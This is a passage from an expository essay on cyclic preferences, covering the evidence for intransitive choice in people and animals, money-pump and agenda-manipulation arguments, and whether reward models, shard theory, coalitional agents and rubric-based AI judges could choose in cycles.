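The evidence had already weakened, even by Tversky's own definition. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that only one of the violations was significant once the statistical test allowed for the shape of the hypothesis. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction. A Bayesian comparison in 2005 again favoured Tversky's conclusion, but its rival models did not include mixtures of rankings.

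They then reran the experiment without screening anyone. Eighteen students at the University of Illinois each made 818 choices from three sets of gambles, one based on Tversky's, one with equal expected values, and one with prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. One choice, drawn at random, was played for real. One student significantly broke the triangle conditions on both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did on the third set. A 5 per cent false-alarm rate would be expected to produce more violations than this.

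Of 107 sets of results pooled across people, including May's, twelve fell outside the limits, four of them significantly, which is again about what chance would produce.

### What the reanalysis leaves open

Pooled results can hide real cycles. Suppose three people in ten always choose in the same cycle, and the other seven have random rankings. The cyclers' three probabilities add up to 3 and the others' to 1.5, so the group's average is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.95. The group passes the test despite its cyclic members. The 107 pooled results are therefore much weaker evidence than the tests on individuals.

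Noise can also hide a cycle in one person. Someone who firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but errs a third of the time, makes each of these choices with probability 2/3. The academic's choices have the same probabilities, so no test on them can distinguish a noisy cycle from a changing ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but prefer the transitive account because it is simpler. In simulations their test detected 76.6 per cent of alternatives spread evenly over all possible choice probabilities, but this is little evidence of its power against a cycle obscured by frequent errors.

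The participant who described the threshold rule in his interview made choices that broke two of the 20 conditions, but not significantly. A mixture of rankings could therefore explain them, even though the rule he described is intransitive. People's accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable, but his matched his choices well, and a changing taste for money or safety would not explain why the switch depended on how far apart the gambles were.

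Asking the same questions again helps to tell settled cycles from slips, because a settled cycle should recur and a slip usually won't. The sociologist Arnold Rose did this in the 1950s, as Moscati recounts. He had 74 students compare 13 crimes in pairs, judging which of each pair was more serious, and repeated the test two months later. He found 341 cycles the first time and 336 the second, but more than 90 per cent of those in the first round did not recur. The rest involved crimes that the students had placed close together in an earlier ranking. Rose blamed carelessness and the lack of a way to declare a tie.

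The number of cycles by itself is a poor measure of inconsistency. In an example from Regenwetter and colleagues, someone choosing between numbers from 0 to 101 prefers the larger, with one exception. If the exception is that they prefer 0 to 2, there is one cycle, but if they prefer 0 to 101, there are a hundred.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum has argued for models that use repeated questions to estimate how often people make errors and to separate those errors from their real preferences. *Risky decision making*, a paper on testing for cycles in choices between gambles, faults earlier claims of intransitivity for failing to allow for a mixture of true preferences, with or without errors. Birnbaum's early studies with this approach found little evidence of cycles, but in 2020 he found some when he applied it to gambles that David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had designed to produce them.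 According to *Testing Transitivity*, the model estimated that 11 per cent of preference patterns followed one cycle and about 18 per cent followed its reverse. The cycles were statistically significant in four of the 11 sets of three gambles.

The 11 per cent fit a preference for whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. That rule resembles majority voting, with the possible outcomes as voters, because it counts the cases in which one gamble wins and ignores how much it wins by. The 18 per cent went the other way, as did most of the few cycles among the Kiel students. If those cycles are real, they suggest that people who choose in circles may be giving large differences extra weight, rather than ignoring their size as a vote does.

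Wang, He and He (2021) returned to May's subject in *Transitive mate preferences*. They had people choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners, for short-term and long-term relationships, and compared four transitive models of the choices with four that allow cycles. The transitive models fitted better, and participants rarely showed cycles. The best model was the strictest, which requires that someone who usually chooses A over B and B over C choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. This is good evidence that cycles are rare in choosing partners, but weaker evidence that people don't choose by counting criteria. A vote among three unrelated criteria seldom cycles, so even a person who always counted would show few cycles unless someone had arranged the options as May did.

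Averaging can create false consistency as well as false cycles. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that some language models' averaged answers formed an ordering and fit random rankings well, although most of the separate sets of answers did not fit random rankings.

### Birds and bees

Animals can't be asked about their reasons, and a hungry animal may value food differently from one trial to the next, so the same statistical problems apply to them. The best evidence for cycles comes from Thomas Waite's 2001 study of gray jays, North American birds of the crow family. Waite focused on one predicted cycle and tested each pair of options separately, which raises the risk of a false positive. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed his data and tested all the triangle conditions together, four of the 12 birds still violated them significantly.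 If every bird had been choosing from transitive rankings, the probability of four or more false positives would have been about 1 in 450.

This evidence is stronger than any in their reanalysis of human choices, but it still depends on each bird's state being unrelated to the pair on offer. A jay that was hungrier when offered one pair than when offered another could violate the conditions without having a cyclic preference at any moment.

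The evidence for cycles in honey bees is weaker. Sharoni Shafir's 1994 study, a standard citation for intransitive choice in animals, also concentrated on a single cycle and tested the pairs separately, but it was not among the data that Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed. Wasson and colleagues cite two other studies that found transitive choices in animals under models that allow for variation. Neither the jay results nor the bee results are evidence specifically of counting criteria.

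## How an agent with a cycle can be exploited

An agent whose pairwise preferences form a cycle can be exploited without paying anyone. If the flat-hunter drops a flat for good once it loses a comparison, she ends up with the flat she sees last, so a broker who arranges the viewings can choose which one she takes. If he wants to rent out B, he shows her A and C first.

She may see this coming. If she knows that B is next, she can work out that keeping C will leave her with B, whereas keeping A will leave her with A. She prefers A to B, so she keeps A, although C beats it by two criteria to one. The broker then needs a different order, but he still controls the result:

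| First comparison | Flat held back | Winner if she considers only the flats in front of her | Winner if she looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
| A against C | B | B | A |

To let B to a client who looks ahead, he should hold back C.

### Ending up worse on every criterion

The broker can do more damage with flat D, the poor copy of B that ranks directly behind it on each criterion. The four flats now rank A, B, D, C on rent, B, D, C, A on quiet, and C, A, B, D on the journey. He starts her on B and brings in the others one at a time:

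- A replaces B because it is better on rent and the journey.
- C replaces A because it is better on quiet and the journey.
- D replaces C because it is better on rent and quiet.

Every vote is two to one, and she ends up in D, although all three criteria rank B above it. She never compares B with D because she rejected B in the first round. Nothing limits how far D can be from her work. D already loses to C on the journey, so it could be three hours from her office and still win on rent and quiet. (If she knew the whole order in advance, she would see that taking C leads to D, and she would stay in A.)

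By the theorem mentioned earlier, paths like this one can lead almost anywhere when the options vary continuously. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, assumed only that each voter's preferences are continuous and that no two voters rank the options identically throughout any neighbourhood. The paths can even end at an option that every voter likes less than the starting point.

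When an agent chooses by majority vote among criteria such as rent, quiet and the journey, three steps are enough to leave her worse off on all of them. Suppose that flats exist with every combination of scores, and the flat-hunter starts in one that scores 10 on everything. A flat with scores of 11, 11 and 0 beats it on rent and quiet. One with 12, 0 and 1 beats that on rent and the journey. One with 5, 5 and 5 then wins on quiet and the journey, and she has lost half her original score on every criterion. In the first two steps, the broker offers small gains on two criteria and a large loss on the third, which leaves her in a flat so poor on quiet and the journey that a mediocre one beats it.

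McKelvey's result also means that an agent would do little to repair its preferences by counting X as at least as good as Y whenever some chain of majority votes leads from Y to X. That relation is transitive, but because such chains connect almost any two options, it would rate nearly all of them as equally good. Similar results hold for any rule under which one side always wins, however the voters split into two camps, so giving the criteria unequal weights offers little protection unless one criterion outweighs all the others combined.

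A real list of flats has gaps, so the broker may not have a flat with scores of 12, 0 and 1 when he needs one. The theorem shows that paths exist, but it does not show that anyone could lead a client along them.

### The money pump

A broker can also charge for the swaps. In a *money pump*, the agent accepts each trade in a series and ends up where it started, but with less money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, traces the first example to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. In it, an academic can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is $500 and the higher pay when it is $1,000. In Gustafsson's version, the dean takes $20 for each change of contract, and after three changes the academic has his original offer and is $60 poorer.

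The flat-hunter could do the same by paying £10 to swap A for C, £10 to swap C for B and £10 to swap B for A. This assumes that she would pay something for any swap she would make for free. Whether an agent that counts criteria would do so depends on how the fee enters the count.

Suppose she treats the fee as a fourth criterion, alongside rent, quiet and the journey. C beats A on quiet and the journey, but A is better on rent and keeping it saves the fee, so the vote is a 2–2 tie. The other two swaps also tie, so she has no reason to accept any of them, and even a one-penny fee stops the money pump at the first offer. The drawback is that she would also refuse to pay a penny to move to a flat that was far quieter and much nearer to work if its rent was higher.

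With more criteria, the protection disappears. Suppose she also considers heating bills, storage and the distance to the shops, which rank the flats in the same order as rent, quiet and the journey respectively. Each swap now wins by 4–2 without a fee and by 4–3 with one. A fee of £10,000 is still only one vote against the swap, so she would pay it as readily as £10, for as long as her money lasted.

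The fee adds one vote against each swap, so a swap still passes only if it originally led by at least two votes. In a cycle of three options, this requires at least six equal criteria. With five, the votes for the three swaps add up to at most ten, so at least one swap passes by only 3–2, and the fee turns that into a tie. Longer cycles need fewer criteria. In the earlier cycle of four options and four criteria, each swap wins by 3–1, or 3–2 after the fee. Three criteria are never enough, because every swap would have to win unanimously, and unanimous preferences cannot cycle.

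Requiring a large majority does not prevent exploitation when there are many options. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, describes a case with 100 options and 100 criteria in which each option in the cycle loses to the next by 99 to 1. A fee for switching would add one criterion against the trade, making the vote 99 to 2.

The broker can also exploit a flat-hunter with only three criteria if he takes his money through the rent. Suppose that A costs £900 a month, B £1,000 and C £1,100. She starts in B, swaps it for A and then swaps A for C, both for free. The broker then offers her B again at £1,050. She accepts because B is still cheaper and quieter than C. She is now back in B, paying £50 a month more. If she counts one-off charges as part of the rent, he can charge any amount for the swap from A to C, because C already loses to A on rent.

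Gustafsson's arguments need some premise to the effect that if an agent prefers X to Y, there is a slightly worse version of X that it still prefers to Y. This version can be worse in any respect the agent cares about. The flat-hunter with three criteria fails this condition for cash that she counts separately, but meets it for rent, noise and travelling time, as long as these vary in small enough steps.

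### Seeing the offers coming

The philosopher Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that someone with cyclic preferences can see where the trades are leading and refuse, and need not act "as if he wore blinders". Suppose the flat-hunter is in A and knows the broker will offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B with a fee. Assume from here on that the fee is too small to reverse any of her preferences. At the last offer she would pay, because she prefers A with the fee to B. Taking B would therefore lead to A with the fee, and she prefers C to that. So she accepts the first offer, refuses the second and stays in C without paying anything. Reasoning back from the last choice in this way is called *backward induction*.

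Rabinowicz showed in 1997 that a persistent broker can exploit her even if she foresees where his offers lead. Suppose he will make exactly three offers and will repeat any offer she refuses. She will accept the last one, because it is always for a flat that she prefers to the one she has. Refusing an earlier offer only leaves her one step behind at the end. If she accepts all three, she finishes in A with the fee paid. If she refuses the first, she finishes in B, which she likes less than A with the fee paid. So she accepts all three.

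This argument has a weakness. To decide on the first offer, she must predict what she would do after refusing it, although by her own reasoning refusing it would be irrational. Someone who had just made an irrational choice might no longer trust herself to choose well later. To remove this problem, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, put the payment first. The flat-hunter starts in A, and the broker makes these offers in order, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

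1. Pay a fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with C, so she would accept it and get B, which she prefers to C. This means that refusing the first offer would leave her with B. She prefers A with the fee to B, so she accepts the first offer and pays to keep a flat she already had.

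The argument now requires only that she trust herself to choose rationally after making rational choices. Suppose that refusing the first two offers were rational. She would then still trust herself at the third offer and take C, which makes refusing B a mistake. So if refusing the first offer were rational, she would take B at the second. But that makes refusing the first offer a mistake too, so she accepts it and pays.

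Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the series so that the agent pays more than a million dollars at the outset. Each later offer costs one cent less than the one before it, and the agent must be willing to pay one cent more to get an option it prefers to the next one. An agent with six criteria can be exploited without such a series, because A beats B by 4–3 whatever the fee. The flat-hunter with three criteria won't pay cash, but the broker can ask her to accept a noisier version of A instead. A already loses to B on quiet, so the extra noise doesn't change the vote, and she would rather move to a flat identical to A but above a nightclub than refuse and end up in B.

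### Plans, memory and refusing to trade

A different defence is to make a plan and keep to it, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called *resolute choice*. If the flat-hunter decides at the start to stay in A and then refuses every offer, none of these pumps works. Her rule doesn't settle which flat to plan for, since A, B and C beat one another in a circle. It does rule out A with a fee, because plain A beats both that option and everything that option beats.

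Gustafsson replies that the agent must still be willing to follow the plan at the last offer in the series. At that point she could have C for free, she prefers C to A, and nobody can charge her any more. If she refuses C, she acts against her own preference. If she has come to prefer A, she no longer has the cycle, and a defence that requires her to give up the cycle supports the case against having one.

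She could count keeping to the plan as a criterion. With three other criteria, the vote on the last offer would then tie 2–2, and she could stay in A. With six, C would still win 4–3. To keep her in A, the plan would need more weight than an ordinary criterion, which would change her decision rule.

Rabinowicz accepts that resolute choosers escape the money pump, provided they can make a reasonable choice from the whole set of options. But he denies that rationality requires them to be resolute, since he thinks rationality applies to each action separately and not to the series as a whole.

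Memory might also help. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the standard reasoning leaves it out. In the original pump, a flat-hunter who remembers that she once had A for nothing can refuse to buy it back. In a version where she pays first, she has no earlier trades to remember. She could still refuse because she dislikes paying for what she already has, but she would then end up with B, which she likes less than keeping A and paying the fee. Gustafsson considers this refusal irrational. He argues that because she knows she won't keep A for free, she should treat that option as already lost.

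That verdict seems harsh, since she has kept her money. Refusing looks sensible to anyone who doubts that her count of criteria measures what is good for her. But she still avoided the loss by overruling the count.

She could also refuse every trade. No series of offers could then leave her worse off, but she would turn down even a flat that was better on all her criteria. She could avoid that loss by accepting only swaps that are better on every criterion, which would make her the committee of vetoes described earlier.

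The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a subtler policy in 2017. It forbids any step that could lead to an outcome the agent would not choose from the full list, if she can avoid such steps. Under this policy, the flat-hunter refuses to pay for A and takes B for free at the next offer.

Gustafsson answers with a pump in which she can't avoid such steps. The broker assigns her A, B or C by lot, with equal chances. After the draw, he offers to swap her flat for the one she prefers to it, in return for two fees. Whichever flat she draws, she will accept the swap. But the swaps turn A into C, C into B and B into A, so each flat is still equally likely, and she would pay two fees for the same chances. Before the draw, the broker offers to cancel the swaps for a single fee, and she does better to accept. She could have the same chances for free by refusing every offer, but she knows that she would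 not refuse a swap after the draw.

### Whether being open to the pump is irrational

Gustafsson uses these pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, whether or not anyone ever exploits them. The argument needs the following premises:

- The agent can predict its own later choices, at least those it would face after choosing rationally.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for nothing.
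- Every strict preference survives some small worsening of the preferred option.
- What it is rational to choose depends only on the options still available, and not on earlier plans or lost opportunities.
- The series of offers is possible, though it need not be likely.
- If having certain preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

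The fourth premise rules out the defences based on plans and memory, so anyone who accepts those defences has to reject it. The last premise extends the conclusion from the few agents who meet an exploiter to every agent with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson defends it by arguing that whether someone is rational should not depend on the situation she happens to be in. But a flat-hunter who expects never to meet such a broker may reasonably ask why she should give up a convenient method to protect herself from him.

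Rabinowicz's position is closer to hers. He helped to build the strongest money pumps, but denies that being exploitable is enough to prove cyclic preferences irrational. *Safeguards of a disunified mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) argues that an exploiter succeeds only against someone who decides separately on matters that she could have decided together. His advice to avoid cycles therefore applies to people who want to decide one thing at a time. This matters for majority voting among criteria, whose main attraction is that it lets a person compare options two at a time.

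### How much harm a cycle does in practice

Bar-Hillel and Margalit call the penalties of a cycle "at least a nuisance" but deny that these penalties always outweigh the benefits of the rule that produced it. They compare such rules to rounding in arithmetic. The employer who ignores small gaps in intelligence reverses the order only between applicants who are close. Judging everyone more carefully might take more effort than avoiding those mistakes is worth.

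This defends the threshold rule well but voting only weakly, because a vote can reverse the order of options that are far from equal, as the flat three hours from the office shows. The flat-hunter could rely on counting as a rough approximation only if she already knew that the flats did not differ too much on any criterion, and she would have to look at the sizes of the differences to know that.

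A money pump doesn't work on every cycle. In an example from Bar-Hillel and Margalit, runner A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.65. Someone with a bet on A to beat B would not pay to switch to C, because C is not in that race. The bettor might pay to exchange the bet for one on C to beat A, but would then stop, since no bet on the other two races has a better chance of winning. Whoever schedules the races can still favour one of the runners. The flat-hunter isn't protected in this way, because a flat's rent and noise are the same whatever she compares it with.

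People also notice. Bar-Hillel and Margalit observe that people are more willing to weigh one criterion against another once they realise that they are choosing in a circle. Gustafsson cites evidence that people do not let anyone pump them continuously, and takes it as a sign that they have learned the lesson of the argument. A person can usually learn it after one lap. (Whether losses like these would train a cycle out of an AI system is a separate question.)

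Besides a client with a cycle, the broker needs to know how she ranks the flats on each criterion, so that he can choose which swap to offer next. He must have all the flats available, because she may stop at any of them. Her criteria must stay the same throughout, and she must have no other broker who would rent her the flat she wants without the fee. He must also collect his payment in a form that doesn't turn a majority of her criteria against any swap.

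A client who looks ahead can be exploited this way only if she also believes that the exploiter will make the later offers. She pays to keep A only because she expects him to offer B and then C. If she thinks he is bluffing, she can refuse to pay, and if she is right, she keeps A for free.

Someone who only sets the agenda needs much less. He doesn't have to take any money or bring her back to where she started, and each flat has to win only one ordinary comparison. To get a particular result, he has to know roughly how she will vote. But even a broker who knows nothing about her criteria determines which flat she takes when he schedules the viewings for his own convenience.

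## Whether AI systems decide by anything like a vote

Someone could exploit an AI system the way the broker exploits the flat-hunter only if the system's choices between pairs of options formed a cycle. Whether they do depends on how the system combines the considerations relevant to a choice. Researchers often call this voting, but most of the systems and proposals they describe this way add up scores or draw lots. A system that adds fixed scores cannot cycle, and one that draws lots follows a consistent ranking on each draw. Cycles become possible when a system judges two options together, or when the options on offer change what it takes into account.

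### Adding, drawing and voting

Suppose an AI system chooses between the three flats, two at a time, using rent, quiet and the journey. It could add up the scores, count the criteria in favour of each flat, or pick one criterion at random and follow it for that choice. If it settles ties with a coin, the three rules give these probabilities:

| Rule | A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Effect of making A far cheaper |
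|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding scores | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 | A beats both B and C |
| Drawing a criterion | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | None |
| Voting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | None |

Under the triangle condition, the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A sum to at most 2 for any fixed lottery over transitive rankings. A lottery over ABC, BCA and CAB reaches 2 because each ranking agrees with two of those three choices. A majority vote among the same rankings gives 3 because it always picks A over B, B over C and C over A.

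An experimenter therefore needs few questions to tell a reliable vote from a lottery. If she asks about each pair ten times, starting afresh each time, a system that votes gives the cyclic answer all 30 times. A system that picks a criterion at random for each question does so with probability (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000. A noisy vote is harder to distinguish from a lottery, and if it errs a third of the time, the two give the cyclic answer equally often.

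A sum above 2 does not prove that a system votes. A threshold on one criterion or the S-shaped function from the earlier example can also produce a reliable cycle. A sum above 2 rules out a lottery only if its odds are the same for every pair. A lottery that tends to draw rent when the system compares A with B, and quiet when it compares B with C, can also push the sum above 2. To identify a vote, the experimenter also has to change the sizes of the differences and check that the choices stay the same.

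### Judging options separately or together

A system that scores each option alone and takes the highest score has a utility function, so it cannot cycle in a fixed context, however it arrives at the scores. Many developers train language models with a *reward model* of this kind, which gives each answer a number. They often fit it to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each option has a positive score s and

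P(X over Y) = s(X) / (s(X) + s(Y)).

In a Bradley–Terry model, the option with the higher score is always more likely to be chosen, so the model cannot reproduce cyclic preferences like those in rock-paper-scissors, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes. Ten options form 45 pairs, each with its own probability, but the model has only nine free parameters to fit them.

A language model that reads both options in one prompt need not base its choice on a difference between two scores. It might score the flats separately and compare the results, or it might compare the flats criterion by criterion. It might also favour whichever flat comes first. Presenting both options together makes a cycle possible, but finding out whether there is one requires checking the model's answers.

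### Shards that bid

*Shard theory*, a research programme that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner started, describes an agent as a collection of learned influences called shards. Past rewards shape each shard, which is active only in some contexts. In a standard example, a baby that has enjoyed juice acquires a juice-shard, which may become active only when the baby sees a certain kind of bottle. In its supporters' 2022 account, shards make "bids" to a planner rather than voting directly on actions. These bids influence the planner in ways that have led to juice, or whatever else the shards favour, in the past.

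Shard theory left open what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has and how the planner combines them. One supporter later conceded that this was a "substantial gap". These details determine whether an agent made of shards can have cyclic preferences.

If each active shard gives every plan a number and the planner picks the plan with the highest total, the agent cannot cycle while the same shards are active, because each plan has a single total. This remains true if there is a cap on the number a shard can give each plan. But if the planner compares plans two at a time and caps how far each shard can push it towards one of them, the cap applies to the differences between the shard's numbers, and the agent can cycle as the flat-hunter does.

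An agent can also cycle with no limits at all if the plans in view determine which shards are active. Let rent, quiet and the journey each have a shard, and let a shard wake only when it sees a flat that scores 3 on its criterion, as the juice-shard wakes at the sight of the bottle. The planner simply adds the scores from the active shards:

| Flats in view | Active shards | Totals | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
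| A and B | Rent, quiet | A 4, B 5 | B |
| B and C | Quiet, journey | B 4, C 5 | C |
| C and A | Journey, rent | C 4, A 5 | A |

This is the reverse of the cycle that voting produces. Each shard scores each flat the same way throughout, and the agent never counts votes. With all three flats in view, all three shards are active and the flats tie at 6. An agent like this has coherent preferences within any one context but not across contexts.

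Shards could also decide by lottery. In a toy model from 2022, each shard puts out one number, which sets the chance that the agent follows that shard's advice. The model illustrated the theory's claim that shards which plan ahead gain control over time. For instance, a shard that pursues health might steer a person away from sweet shops, so that the shard for sweets is rarely active and stops being reinforced. If one shard eventually decides everything, it is a dictator in Arrow's sense, and the preference cycles disappear.

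Nobody can yet check which of these accounts, if any, is right. In 2022 shard theory had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a neural network, so nobody could measure the shards' bids.

### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2025 that agents consist of smaller agents that cooperate and compete, an idea he called *coalitional agency*. He objected to the standard view, based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, that such a coalition should add up its members' utilities with fixed weights. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to the amount they get. Maximizing a weighted sum then gives all the cake to one of them, unless the weights are equal, in which case every way of sharing the cake has the same sum. No choice of weights makes the coalition prefer a fair division.

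Ngo would instead have the members agree on a procedure that each does best by following honestly. In his sketch, a prediction market combines their beliefs and an auction decides whose plan the agent carries out. He reserves voting for disagreements about values, because no later event can settle them as it can settle a bet about the future.

Ngo favours the random ballot, a voting rule that Toby Ord and a co-author had proposed for moral decisions. Each member names a favourite, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Arrow's theorem does not apply, because it concerns rules without chance. For the flats, the random ballot gives the 2/3 probabilities in the table above. An agent built to Ngo's design would thus satisfy the triangle condition if its members' votes did not depend on the pair on offer.

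An agent that draws lots to decide which moral theory to follow may act on a theory it barely believes. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) illustrates this with a "doomsday button". Suppose an agent has 0.1 per cent confidence in a theory that recommends an action every other theory abhors, such as shutting down the internet for good. If it draws a theory afresh for every decision, it has a 63 per cent chance of taking that action at least once in a thousand decisions. Drawing lots also misses compromises. If one theory scores three actions 0, 99 and 100 and another scores them 100, 99 and 0, the agent never takes the middle action, although that action almost fully satisfies both theories.

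One critic of Ngo's case against adding replied that if Alice really valued cake in proportion to its amount, she would accept a deal that gave all of it to whoever was easier to supply, because she would expect more cake overall. Ngo answered that such a deal rewards both parties for exaggerating how hard they are to supply, and gives the loser a reason to break it. These problems arise only if the parts of a mind can deceive one another or break agreements, which criteria such as rent and quiet cannot do. Ngo thinks that goals which learn from experience will develop strategies for winning conflicts with other goals, and that this seems to happen in people. If he is wrong about that, his main objection to adding is much weaker.

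### Adding inside a neural network

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) developed part of this idea mathematically in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for outcomes it favours more, and compare two ways of merging the distributions of several members. *Linear pooling* averages the probabilities, which they describe as equivalent to picking one member at random and letting it decide. *Logarithmic pooling* multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of its member's weight, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding their logarithms, and they define a member's utility as the logarithm of its probability, so this rule adds utilities.

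Linear and logarithmic pooling treat compromises differently. Suppose one member gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01, and an equally weighted member gives them 0.01, 0.30 and 0.69. Linear pooling gives 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, so the second outcome, the compromise, is the least likely. Logarithmic pooling gives about 0.18, 0.64 and 0.18, which makes the compromise the most likely.

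Lee and colleagues prefer logarithmic pooling partly because of how language models work. A model gives each possible next word a score called a *logit*, which is then converted into a probability. Some methods of analysis treat a network's logits as a sum of contributions from its components. Lee and colleagues also prove that when there are at least three outcomes, logarithmic pooling can make every member better off, by its own measure, than it would be alone, which linear pooling can never do.

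This is weak evidence that language models contain separate agents whose preferences combine. One of the paper's theorems shows that any distribution can be split into any number of different members that pool to give the original. Every model can therefore be split this way, whether or not the members correspond to anything inside it.

Even if the contributions add up, the model's preferences can cycle, because each contribution may depend on the pair in the prompt. Suppose a model reads descriptions of two flats and answers "first" or "second". One component raises the logit of "first" by 1 if the first flat has the lower rent and reduces it by 1 otherwise, and two others do the same for quiet and the journey. Adding these contributions amounts to a noisy majority vote. For A against B they are +1, −1 and +1, which sum to 1, so the model answers "first" 73 per cent of the time. It chooses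 B over C and C over A with the same probability, so the three probabilities sum to 2.19, above the limit of 2 for any fixed lottery over rankings.

### Votes between moral theories

Ecoffet and Lehman, then at Uber AI Labs, explicitly built voting into their agents. The agents learn by trial and error but have no single reward to pursue. Instead, they divide their confidence between moral theories that may have no common scale. Ecoffet and Lehman tested two ways of combining the theories in small grid versions of the trolley problem, where the agent can divert a runaway trolley from a group of people towards one bystander.

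In *Nash voting*, each theory has a budget to spend on votes for or against each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting the votes by its confidence in each theory. Although votes can be of any size, in a single decision between two actions each theory does best to spend its whole budget on the action it prefers, however slight the preference. Ecoffet and Lehman found that the theory with more of the agent's confidence then won, no matter how many lives were at stake. If three equally trusted theories ranked three actions as the criteria rank the flats, voting this way on each pair separately would produce the majority cycle. The experiments used only two theories, utilitarianism and a rule-based theory, so they could not show this. If the agent expects to face further decisions on the same budget, the theories save votes for larger stakes, and how strongly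 each theory prefers an action matters again.

*Variance voting* adds scores more directly. The agent rescales each theory's scores so that their typical spread is 1, weights them by its confidence in the theory and takes the action with the highest total. For a given set of scales, this cannot produce a cycle. The scales depend on the available actions, however, and the authors show that an action nobody wants can change the choice. They give these scores, where the trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it:

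| Theory | Divert the trolley | Do nothing | Trigger doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Rule-based theory | −1 | 0 | −10 |

In a simplified version with five people on the track and scales set by this one decision, the agent diverts the trolley if its confidence in utilitarianism is above 50 per cent and doomsday is not an option. If doomsday is an option, that confidence must exceed about 89 per cent, because doomsday's value of −300 stretches the utilitarian scale so much that the difference between one death and five almost disappears.

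Rescaling scores before adding them can also turn the sum into a majority vote. If a theory scores only two options and does not rate them equally, rescaling always makes the scores +1 and −1, whatever they were before. An agent that rescaled separately for each pair of flats would therefore give every criterion one vote per pair, and would cycle. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents avoid this because they average the spread of each theory's scores over all the situations in their environment, which gives each theory a stable scale. An AI system that tries to treat its criteria fairly by rescaling them for each comparison lacks that stable scale and can cycle.

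### Rubrics that score one answer at a time

The most common explicit use of several criteria today is in training language models. Developers write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a second language model judges answers against it. Its judgments become the training reward.

Most of these systems add scores. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, describe summing or averaging the criterion scores as the default. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weighted sum of the criteria that each answer meets. It also points out that these scores determine which of two answers is better, but knowing which answer is preferred does not reveal which criteria either one met.

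Some AI systems treat each criterion as met or unmet and reward an answer for the number it meets. This method cannot produce a cycle, as counting the criteria on which one answer beats another can, because it ranks answers by their own totals. However, it produces many ties. With Mistral-7B as the judge on one dataset, Fan and colleagues found that ranking by the judge's raw scores put 75 per cent of groups of answers in a fully correct order, while ranking by counts did so for only 31 per cent.

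Their own method limits extreme scores with upper and lower bounds estimated from the current group of answers. Like the ceiling on each shard's bids, this cannot create a cycle within a group, because it adjusts each answer's scores before any comparison. RLVR², another method they discuss, keeps only the order of the answers on each criterion, but turns those orders into numbers before combining them. In both methods, an answer's reward depends on which other answers are in the group.

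Fan and colleagues also found that equal weights do not give criteria equal influence. The gap between a judge's scores for good and bad answers may be far larger on one criterion than on another, which gives the first criterion more influence. When the researchers used the correct labels to equalise these gaps, the share of groups in the right order fell from 75 to 70 per cent, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion.

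### Judges that compare two answers

AI judges can often predict people's choices better by comparing answers directly. *CriterAlign* (2026), which concerns preferences between pieces of code, reports that scoring each answer separately against a rubric agreed with people's choices 47.5 to 50.3 per cent of the time, depending on how the system combined the criteria. A judge that compared two answers under each criterion reached 61.8 per cent, and the full method reached 66.3 per cent. Developers therefore have a reason to use judges that compare answers, whose preferences can cycle, though these figures don't measure how often that happens.

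The designs combine the verdicts in different ways, and none of those below simply picks the answer that wins on more criteria. *RightDiff* (2026) comes close, since its judge names a winner or a tie on every criterion. But the instructions for the final verdict ask for the decisive criterion, and they rank a criterion that "one side fails badly" above one that a side fails narrowly. If the widest gap always decides, the flats form the reverse cycle, with B beating A on quiet, C beating B on the journey and A beating C on rent. The instructions also rank central criteria above peripheral ones, which would prevent the cycle if one criterion were always central and never tied.

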